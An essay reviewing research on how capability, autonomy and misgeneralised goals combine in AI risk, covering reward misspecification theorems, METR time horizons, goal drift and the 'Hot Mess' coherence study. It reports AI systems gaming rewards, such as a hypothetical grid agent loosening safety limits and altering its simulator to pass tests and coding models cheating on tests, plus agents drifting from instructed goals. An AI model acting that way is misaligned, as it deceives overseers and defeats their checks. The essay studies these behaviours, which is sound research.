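Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). The σ term is unnecessary in this case. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and each outcome is attainable in one environment out of 1,000. We can imagine sorting the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which is attainable.

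1. The designer fixes the proxy without knowing which group that will be.
2. The agent finds out, and goes for the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.
3. For the agent to end up safe 80% of the time, the top-scoring outcomes of the 1,000 groups must therefore be safe 80% of the time on average.
4. Without any information about preferences, each would be safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes at least D(0.8, 0.01) = 4.6 bits per group, and spreading the effort evenly over the groups is the cheapest way to reach the average.
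5. Since rewards are independent, what the designer conveys about one group is no help with another. The total is at least 1,000 × 4.6 = 4,600 bits.

With only 1,000 bits, the agent would be safe at most 28% of the time. The general proof replaces the groups with a ranking of outcomes by the proxy. The agent goes down the ranking until it reaches an outcome it can attain, so roughly the first 1/p outcomes all need to be good.

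Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the number of bits in the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If 1% of outcomes are safe, about 7 bits are enough to point to a safe one, however long its description. With an attainability of one in a million, the designer in the example would need 4.6 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. The designer would need a terabyte per outcome only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion.

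They may be that rare if we count every possible arrangement of the world, since almost none of them contain a city. But the result then depends mostly on the assumption that rewards are independent. People who want a city don't have to rate arrangements one at a time, because their preferences generalise. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes into known clusters with the same reward. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance that at least one outcome in a cluster is attainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. The change would matter a great deal if attainability were independent within a cluster. With a million outcomes, each having a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the multiplier 1/p falls from a million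 to 1.6. The theorem is correct, but whether real objectives contain too little information depends on how well preferences generalise, and Marklund and colleagues leave most of that question to future work.

### Random behaviour and limited capability

Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. This is closer to an assumption than a result, since the definition of catastrophe only makes sense if uninformed policies do better than policies that optimise an unrelated reward. In the simple case, Marklund and colleagues assume that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. If 90% of policies are safe, a perfect optimiser needs at least 5,500 bits to do as well as an agent choosing at random.

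The assumption is plausible for many systems. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If it acts at random, nobody will accept its code. If it is highly competent and earns reward for reducing outages, it may loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. But in their November paper, Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that random actions could be very harmful in some environments.

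The other side result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents of limited capability. They penalise the agent for straying from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and a number λ sets how much the proxy reward counts relative to this penalty. At λ = 0, the agent simply makes that random choice. Under the theorem, however few bits the designer conveys, some proxy and some λ above zero will make the agent do better than V₀, provided that the uninformed policies differ in true reward. To prove this, they construct a proxy by scaling down the true reward and adding random noise. As λ rises from zero, expected true reward initially grows in proportion to how much the policies differ in true reward, so even a very noisy proxy helps a little.

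The proof doesn't show how large the gain is or how to find the right λ, but the pattern is familiar from training language models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, until strong optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator can't judge well.

### A threshold, not a product

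The main theorem covers perfect optimisation and Goldilocks' Law covers very weak optimisation, so neither describes what happens in between. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) provides a formula and an example that can fill the gap. In the example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. The agent assigns the same values, except that it values the crash at 1.0.

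In their formula, the probability of each setting is proportional to its starting probability times e^(k × the agent's value), where k is the agent's optimising power. Suppose an agent with no power causes a crash 1% of the time and chooses each of the other settings 33% of the time. The formula then gives:

| Optimising power k | Crash risk, correct values | Crash risk, wrong value for crash | Average human value, wrong value for crash |
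|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 7% | 0.81 |
| 20 | below 0.001% | 18% | 0.73 |
| 40 | below 0.001% | 62% | 0.34 |
| 60 | below 0.001% | 92% | 0.07 |

The *extra* risk requires both capability and an error in the objective. Without capability, the risk stays at whatever random behaviour produces, regardless of the objective, and without error, capability removes the risk. But the extra risk is not a separable product of the two, because the effect of capability reverses depending on whether the objective is right, as in the earlier calculation for systems that plan. Raising k from 0 to 10 multiplies the crash risk by almost seven when the objective is wrong and divides it by more than a thousand when the objective is right. Measuring odds instead of probabilities doesn't remove this reversal.

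With the wrong objective, the risk follows an S-shaped curve, so "threshold" is a reasonable description, although the curve has no sharp corner. The turning point depends on how rare the crash is initially and how much the agent prefers it. Average performance is also a poor warning sign, because at k = 10 people are better off on average than with the powerless agent, even though crashes are almost seven times as common.

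The size of an error also doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state of a finite world as perfect, a wrong value for a single state can be enough for catastrophe as power grows without limit. In a continuous world, they construct catastrophic values for any error rate above zero by adding a thin spike at the worst state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, had already built an example in which slightly confusing a means with an end leads to severe misalignment.

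### Experiments on where the turn comes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had looked for such turning points experimentally in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: managing highway traffic, setting rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing a shooting game. They trained networks of different sizes on each reward, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly.

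In the best-known case, the designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Smaller neural networks let cars merge onto the highway, which slows traffic slightly. Larger ones stop the merging cars on the ramp. Average speed rises because most cars are already on the highway, but the people on the ramp are stuck. This was the only case in which the proxy reward and the true reward were negatively correlated. In most of the others, the proxy was a fairly good guide to the true reward, and the agents still exploited it.

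Larger networks did no harm in the other four cases. When the shooting game rewarded surviving without firing, for example, they flew more skilfully and scored more points. Harm seemed to depend on the kind of error. Giving the right considerations the wrong weights caused harm in one case out of four, while measuring the wrong thing caused harm in three out of four. Longer training, another form of capability, also mattered. In the shooting game, one reward that caused no harm as networks grew did cause harm when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer.

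Pan and colleagues cautioned that abrupt shifts come with little warning. Researchers have since found similar shifts in language models. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models learning to write code first tried to rewrite their tests and failed, then solved problems honestly for about 15 training steps, and began cheating successfully around step 25. This happened in all five runs of each model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in model size, and visible cheating only in models that could also predict what a flawed evaluator would accept.

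The warning problem now looks more manageable, at least for known kinds of cheating. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few reference training runs to predict when cheating will reach half of a new run's attempts. Its median error was 11.3%.

Comparisons between finished models are less consistent. Larger models and those specialised in coding were more prone to cheating in *Countdown-Code* (2026), but *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models cheated less on long programming tasks, though their cheating rate never fell to zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no clear trend over time, and could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder problems. The theorem is about optimising the *same* flawed objective harder, whereas finished models also differ in their training, so these results don't contradict it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of optimisation,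 though it covers only two models. DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, and a related model with extra reinforcement learning cheated 13.9% of the time.

The task can also cause an abrupt change. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cheating jumped when a task grew from four steps to five, because the fifth step was the first that the agent couldn't check for itself.

### Objectives that change and models that don't optimise

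In practice, developers revise objectives when they go wrong. Marklund and colleagues agree that a fixed proxy is not the best option, and note that you can usually patch a failure once you find it. They suggest that the designer could correct the agent as it acts, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about preferences from its surroundings. They leave open when these measures would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

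The simple case suggests that revision could help a great deal. If the designer learns before the agent acts which of the 1,000 groups is attainable, only that group matters, and the minimum falls from 4,600 bits to 4.6. But the designer has to find out before the damage is done, and in the power-grid example the agent has altered the simulator that would have revealed the problem.

The other objection is that trained models may not be consequentialist. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but even if that is true, it doesn't follow that the results apply to the models. Developers usually stop training early, keep the model close to its original version and then freeze it, so the deployed model is not explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a frozen model might still behave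 *as if* it were maximising an objective, and they call for research on when frozen models are safe. They therefore have no proof for the systems that companies deploy, and there are separate doubts about whether models act as consistent optimisers.

### From wrong rewards to wrong goals

The theorem is about misspecified rewards, so it can't explain the CoinRun agent, whose reward was correct. If we apply it to that reward, the error is zero and more capability should only help. To cover goal misgeneralisation, we have to apply it to the goal the agent learned.

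Part of the argument still holds after this change. If a capable agent consistently maximises "go right", the outcome is the same whether the goal came from a bad reward or from ambiguous training. But the proof also requires that, given the true preferences, the proxy is independent of the environment. A learned goal generally isn't, because the agent picks it up from the environment during training, as it picked up "go right" from where the coins happened to be. This dependence could make the outcome better or worse. The world contains a lot of information about human preferences, because people have spent centuries arranging it to suit themselves, but also coincidences like the position of the coins.

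Cross and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with the values an agent has after training, wherever they came from. Their results therefore apply more directly to misgeneralised goals, but they show only that catastrophic values can pass a test of alignment, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values, which their model doesn't include.

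## From more capable models to longer tasks

The agent at the railway junction makes a single choice, but most real agents work through dozens or hundreds of steps. More capable agents usually complete more steps before something goes wrong. Scaling, autonomy and goal misgeneralisation could therefore compound, because greater capability makes longer tasks possible and a longer task gives a wrong goal more opportunities to affect the outcome.

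The best-known measurements of the first link come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks that take people anywhere from 1 second to 30 hours. One of the short ones is to spot the shell script among four file names (3 seconds), and one of the long ones is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of their successful attempts became the task's length. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

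odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.86 would complete half of 100-minute tasks and 80% of 20-minute tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

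The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Where the figure stands in late 2026

Growth has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, came out on 20 November. Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

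The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum user called ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks. In the January suite, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, its horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

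A doubling also represents more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Cheating can distort the figure even more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. This makes it harder to test how the drivers combine, because the standard measure of one driver depends here on how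 researchers score cheating, which belongs to another.

The figures also come mostly from tasks that a computer can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update added some tasks that need judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could use, and that its staff found none of the models' designs useful. Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes and 9 minutes on real research work. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. His method converts scores on a different index into METR horizons, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on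 METR's original suite.

For accident risk, the lower figures are only partly reassuring. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and an agent trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether it has succeeded. The benchmark may therefore be a fair guide to how well a model could carry out harmful actions of that kind, even if it overstates how well the model would plan a research programme.

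### Why small gains per step lengthen tasks so much

Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of finishing is p^n. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the 50% horizon in steps:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99 the horizon is about 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it is about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. The horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles when the error rate halves and grows tenfold when the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, as it does here.

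In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models could keep doing a task correctly when it needed no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn the model received some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Even small models were close to perfect on a single turn, but larger models kept the total right for many more turns. Most of that difference would not show up in a test of short questions.

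The experiments also showed that p, the accuracy per step, fell as the run went on, partly because of the model's own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the model made more errors later, and larger models had this problem too. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. The best of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

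### Whether the failure rate stays constant

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the same idea for whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has a constant **hazard rate**, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each further minute of the task, measured by how long the work would take a human. Its 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would complete 25% of 200-minute tasks, 80% of 32-minute tasks, and 99% of tasks lasting about a minute and a half.

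The constant-hazard model fitted the original METR data well with only one number per agent, and it has a natural explanation if long tasks are chains of steps that can each go wrong. But the 80% horizons in that data are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas the model predicts a factor of three. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an analyst named Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, with a shape parameter that equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if it falls during the task. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then changed his mind and concluded in 2026 that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on.

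Zhao shows that this doesn't follow, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have steps that fail 1% of the time, and the other half have steps that fail 0.1% of the time. Over the first 100 steps, 36% of runs fail. Over the next 100, 25% of the remaining runs fail, and over the 100 after that, 17%. The failure rate appears to halve because the remaining runs are increasingly on easy tasks, even though no task has become safer. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of constant rates can produce METR's curve exactly. So can rates that rise during each task. The four-to-sixfold gap is in that range, so we can't infer from the curve whether the hazard rises or falls during a task.

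Running the same task several times helps to separate hard tasks from bad luck. One anonymous analysis, which Zhao discusses, used METR's repeated runs to correct for difficulty and found hazards that rise during a task. But this analysis too relies on an assumption, that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps every time. The longer tasks came with longer lists, which seemed to account for the largest part of the effect.

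Whether an agent's failure rate is constant affects how often it should be expected to complete tasks far beyond its horizon. With a constant rate, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts at a task ten times its horizon. On METR's curve, with β at 0.86, it would succeed 12% of the time. If METR's curve is right, a developer who assumed a constant rate could wrongly dismiss a long harmful project as beyond the agent's ability.

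### From longer runs to wrong goals

For the second link, let q be the chance that any given step presents a situation where the learned goal and the intended goal part, as when the household robot comes across a clean cup. The chance of at least one such situation in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.001, this probability is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. It rises only because a longer task gives the agent more chances to meet a situation that its training left ambiguous.

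In this formula, q and n combine almost multiplicatively when the risk is low, but less than additively when it is high. Starting from 100 steps, doubling either one raises the risk from 9.5% to 18%. Doubling both raises it to 33%, close to the 35% expected if the effects multiplied and well above the 27% expected if they added. Starting from 1,000 steps, doubling either one raises the risk from 63% to 86%, and doubling both raises it to 98%. Adding the two separate increases would give an impossible 110%. The expected number of parting situations is always q × n, so the effects multiply exactly if the measure is incidents rather than affected runs.

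We can join the two links by assuming that people let an agent run for as many steps as its 50% horizon, and that q stays at 0.001:

| Success per step | 50% horizon | Chance of a parting situation within it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 7% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 50% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99.9% |

Unreliability also offers some protection, because an error can end a run before the agent meets a parting situation. If every error ended the run, the first agent in the table would meet a parting situation only 9% of the time, compared with 91% for the last agent.

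The weak point in this argument is that it treats q as fixed. A more capable model may also learn the intended goal more often, as most of the larger Qwen2.5 models did in the multiple-choice experiment. But a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, so if people lengthen runs to match, q has to fall tenfold in a year to keep the risk per run constant. The Qwen2.5 results suggest that q can fall as models get larger, but they don't show that it falls that fast.

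### Where independence fails

Both formulas assume that steps are independent, and real runs break the assumption in several ways.

Agents correct errors, so a mistake need not make a run fail. Kwa and colleagues read through a sample of failed runs and attributed 12 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4 to repeating actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later model. For an agent that recovers well, p should be the chance of completing a step without an error it *never* fixes, which can be much higher than its accuracy on single steps. Part of the growth in horizons may therefore come from better recovery rather than fewer errors.

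The number of steps in a task depends partly on the agent's errors, because recovering from them takes additional steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A struggling agent is therefore exposed to more unusual situations than one that finishes quickly.

Situations also repeat within a run. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps consists of only 10 kinds of situation, each occurring 100 times, and each kind has a 0.001 chance of being one where the learned and intended goals conflict. The chance that a run contains any conflict is then about 1%, compared with 63% if all 1,000 steps were independent. The expected number of conflicts is still one per run, but they are concentrated in about 1% of runs, each with at least 100. A developer who tests a few dozen runs would probably see none.

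An agent can also change the situations it meets, as the shield-gathering agent did when it destroyed the monsters. Then q rises with n, so the formula understates the risk of long runs.

When an agent's learned goal and the intended goal call for different actions, harm follows only if the agent then does something that matters. It also depends on whether the agent still pursues one goal consistently after so many steps, which is a separate question. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example of a run with 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's workspace.

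### Goals that drift during a run

So far the goal has stayed fixed while the situations changed, but the goal an agent acts on can also shift during a run. Researchers call this **goal drift**. An agent drifts if, compared with a neutral baseline, it deviates from its instructed goal when its surroundings offer competing goals, or after it has spent time on another goal as a means to the instructed one.

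Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured goal drift in a simulated stock-trading job. They gave each agent a goal in its standing instructions, exposed it to pressure towards a different one, and used its investment choices to score how far it drifted. In some runs the agent first had to pursue another goal for a while, to test whether it could stop and turn to its main one. Every model they tested drifted to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in the hardest setting, while weaker models did much worse.

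Arike and colleagues' follow-up tests suggest that one cause is the agent's growing tendency, as the record of a run gets longer, to continue the pattern of its earlier actions regardless of the instructions at the top. This resembles the running-total experiment, where the models' own errors led to further errors. A longer run can therefore lead an agent away from its instructions, as well as reveal a goal that was wrong from the start.

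Goal drift differs from goal misgeneralisation. An agent can lose track of the goal given in its prompt without having learned a wrong goal in training. The two overlap if training instilled something like "carry on as before", which leads to the same behaviour as "follow the instructions" as long as the earlier actions were right.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on Arike and colleagues' code, found that recent models mostly keep to their goal when they start from scratch, but often drift when they continue from the record of a weaker agent that has already drifted. Companies increasingly have agents hand work to one another, so a strong model may start from such a record. Greater capability lowers the risk when a model starts from scratch, but a system's resistance to drift may depend on the weakest model that contributed to the record. Both studies used artificial pressure,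 and 100,000 tokens is short by current standards. Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, has runs of more than 20 million tokens.

### Ability and permission

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. It is therefore not the length of time an AI system can be left alone, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish eight hours' worth of human work in two hours, and a supervisor who checks every hour would see it only once before the end.

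The horizon measures a model's *ability* to work alone, whereas autonomy, as defined at the start, depends on *permission*, meaning how long people let the system act unchecked and what they let it access or change. A model with a longer horizon therefore doesn't necessarily have more autonomy. For example, a programmer can approve every command from a model with a 12-hour horizon, while a small firm can leave a much weaker model in charge of its inbox all weekend.

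The second case shows that long exposure doesn't require a long horizon. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, since anyone could split them up. An agent that answers 1,000 customer emails likewise repeats a short task. Yet it meets as many unfamiliar situations as an agent that spends the same number of steps on one large project, and has as many opportunities to act on a wrong goal if it has one. So the n in the second formula depends on how much people allow the agent to do. Ability affects n only because people generally give longer assignments to systems that can complete them.

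The first link is therefore partly a matter of choice, because scaling lengthens the tasks a model *can* do, but a developer or user decides how many steps pass between checks. With q at 0.001 and a check every 100 steps, there is still a 63% chance that the goals will diverge at least once in 1,000 steps. Checking can limit how long the agent continues after they diverge, provided that the person checking recognises the problem. Limiting access instead restricts particular actions. In the run with 98 actions, requiring someone to approve every account change and outgoing message would have interrupted the agent twice, without affecting the other 96 actions.

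Permission can limit the risk only if the agent respects it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. How long such a group kept running would depend only on the agents' ability.

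## Whether failures on long tasks are consistent or random

A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to act on a wrong goal only if it keeps pursuing that goal. An agent that loses track of what it is doing after 50 steps can still cause damage, but it won't complete a plan that takes 1,000. How scaling, autonomy and goal misgeneralisation combine therefore depends partly on whether AI systems fail on long tasks in a consistent way or make a different mistake each time.

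*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models fail consistently by giving them the same questions and coding tasks at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their failures varied from one attempt to the next. The researchers take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, more autonomy would bring more ordinary accidents but make a wrong goal less dangerous than it seems.

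### Bias and variance

Statisticians split error into two parts. **Bias** is how far the average answer is from the right one, and **variance** is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose someone asks an assistant many times how many chairs to put out for a meeting of ten people. If we measure error as the average squared distance from 10, then

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance **error-incoherence**:

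error-incoherence = variance / error

| Assistant's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 every time | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

A system with a stable wrong goal should fail consistently, like the assistant that always answers 13. But a consistent error doesn't have to come from a goal, since an assistant could also answer 13 every time because it miscounts in the same way.

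On coding tasks, each automatic test counts as 1 if the agent's program passes and 0 if it fails. If an agent fails a test in a share w of its runs, the error is w, the squared bias is w² and the variance is w × (1 − w). Error-incoherence is then 1 − w. It is 0% for a test the agent always fails and 90% for one it fails one time in ten.

### Thirty attempts at every question

The researchers ran their experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. They used two multiple-choice exams, GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on a wide range of school and university subjects. They also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and gave agents up to 250 messages and one hour for each. Questionnaires covered attitudes that matter for safety, such as whether a model objects to shutdown.

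For the exams, the researchers asked each question with ten different sets of sample questions before it and took three answers per set. The variation therefore comes partly from the sample questions and partly from randomness in how models choose words. For one questionnaire item about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this item as an extreme case.

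Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions on every test and for all the leading models. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. On GPQA, the longer and shorter halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. The coding tasks showed a similar pattern when the researchers split the runs by number of actions.

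Giving models a larger reasoning budget made them more accurate and made their errors slightly more consistent, except for Sonnet 4. In the other comparisons, where longer runs went with less consistent errors, the models themselves determined how long they went on. A model may think for longer than usual because it is already confused, and an agent may take many actions because it keeps having to recover from mistakes.

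### Larger models

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the quick questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the questions that took longest, the larger models' errors were less consistent, because bias kept falling with size at about the usual rate while variance fell more slowly. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but the Llama 3 models did not. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

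Part of the effect on hard questions may come from how the measure works. On the squared-error version, a small model that guesses at random among four options has an error-incoherence of 50%. A larger model that is right 70% of the time, and picks each wrong option 10% of the time, has an error-incoherence of 80%. Its wrong answers are no more scattered than the small model's, and it makes fewer than half as many. The measure is higher because the larger model is right more often. The researchers defined the measure as a share of total error to separate the type of error from the error rate, but it doesn't fully do so.

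The finding about length holds despite this problem. Models were less accurate on questions that took them longer. By the same arithmetic, that should usually have lowered their error-incoherence, but it rose. This also answers a commenter's objection that the result is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are random.

The researchers also built an artificial test of whether models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Each network then had to descend on its own from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. As the networks got larger, they got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the correct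 objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

That would be encouraging, because goal misgeneralisation requires the reverse, a system that becomes competent while its goal is still wrong. But the networks always chose their most likely output, so the same starting point always led to the same path. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points. The networks ended up in different wrong places, but each could still have been following a fixed rule.

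### Capability times coherence

The idea behind these experiments comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also co-wrote the paper. He doubted the assumption, common in arguments about AI risk, that a very intelligent system would single-mindedly pursue one goal, since people are the most intelligent animals and have many contradictory aims. He asked five scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fits a single consistent goal. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. However, the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he described the survey as a pilot.

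He also suggested how the two properties might combine:

effective capability ≈ total capability × fraction applied coherently

Sohl-Dickstein's formula for effective capability multiplies total capability by the coherent fraction. If total capability doubles while the coherent fraction falls from 80% to 60%, effective capability rises by half. If the fraction falls to 30% instead, effective capability drops by a quarter. The two factors don't vary independently if coherence falls as intelligence rises. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that more intelligent systems could become less coherent and still get better at achieving their aims, and he called for experiments to test this.

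Autonomy could matter in a similar way. Suppose that an agent starts a run with a wrong goal and has some fixed chance at each step of losing track of it for good. The number of steps it takes towards the wrong goal is then, on average:

| Chance per step of losing the goal | Run of 100 steps | Run of 1,000 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63 | 100 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1% | 95 | 632 | 6.6 times |
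| Zero | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |

Careless accidents keep increasing with the length of the run rather than levelling off like this. If every step carries the same small chance of an accidental deletion, a run ten times as long will contain ten times as many deletions on average, whatever the agent's goal. For an agent that loses its goal 1% of the time, extra autonomy therefore mostly adds careless accidents, and the combined risk is close to the sum of the risks from autonomy and a wrong goal, whereas the two risks multiply if the agent never loses its goal. If more capable agents are also more persistent, scaling would move the combined risk from a sum towards a product.

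The Hot Mess experiments can't show which row of the table is realistic, because they compare separate runs. An agent that picked a new wrong goal at the start of each run and kept it to the end would have high error-incoherence, even though it would be dangerous in the way the table's last row describes. Error-incoherence would be low if an agent drifted in the same direction in every run. The goal-drift experiments are more relevant to the table because they follow an agent through a single run.

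### The dispute over what the measure means

A forum user called RobertM makes several objections in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). The most important is that the share of a model's error that is incoherent doesn't show how large the error is. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, nearly all its error is incoherent, but it makes hardly any errors. He asks why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals contrary to human interests. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as highly coherent.

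The same objection applies to the finding about length. If squared bias rises from 2 to 4 on a longer task while variance rises from 2 to 12, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though the consistent part of the error, squared bias, has doubled. Something similar happened on the science questions, where bias and variance both grew with the length of the reasoning but variance grew faster. Even if we accept bias as a stand-in for a wrong goal, these results don't show that the goal's effect weakens on longer tasks.

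RobertM also objects to that stand-in. The small networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they were unable to follow the path, whereas the worry about misaligned AI is about what a system is inclined to do when it is able. Bias can reflect a lack of capability as well as a harmful propensity, so a fall in bias as networks grow may only mean that they have become more competent. The experiment could come out the same way whether or not larger systems are more likely to have the right goal.

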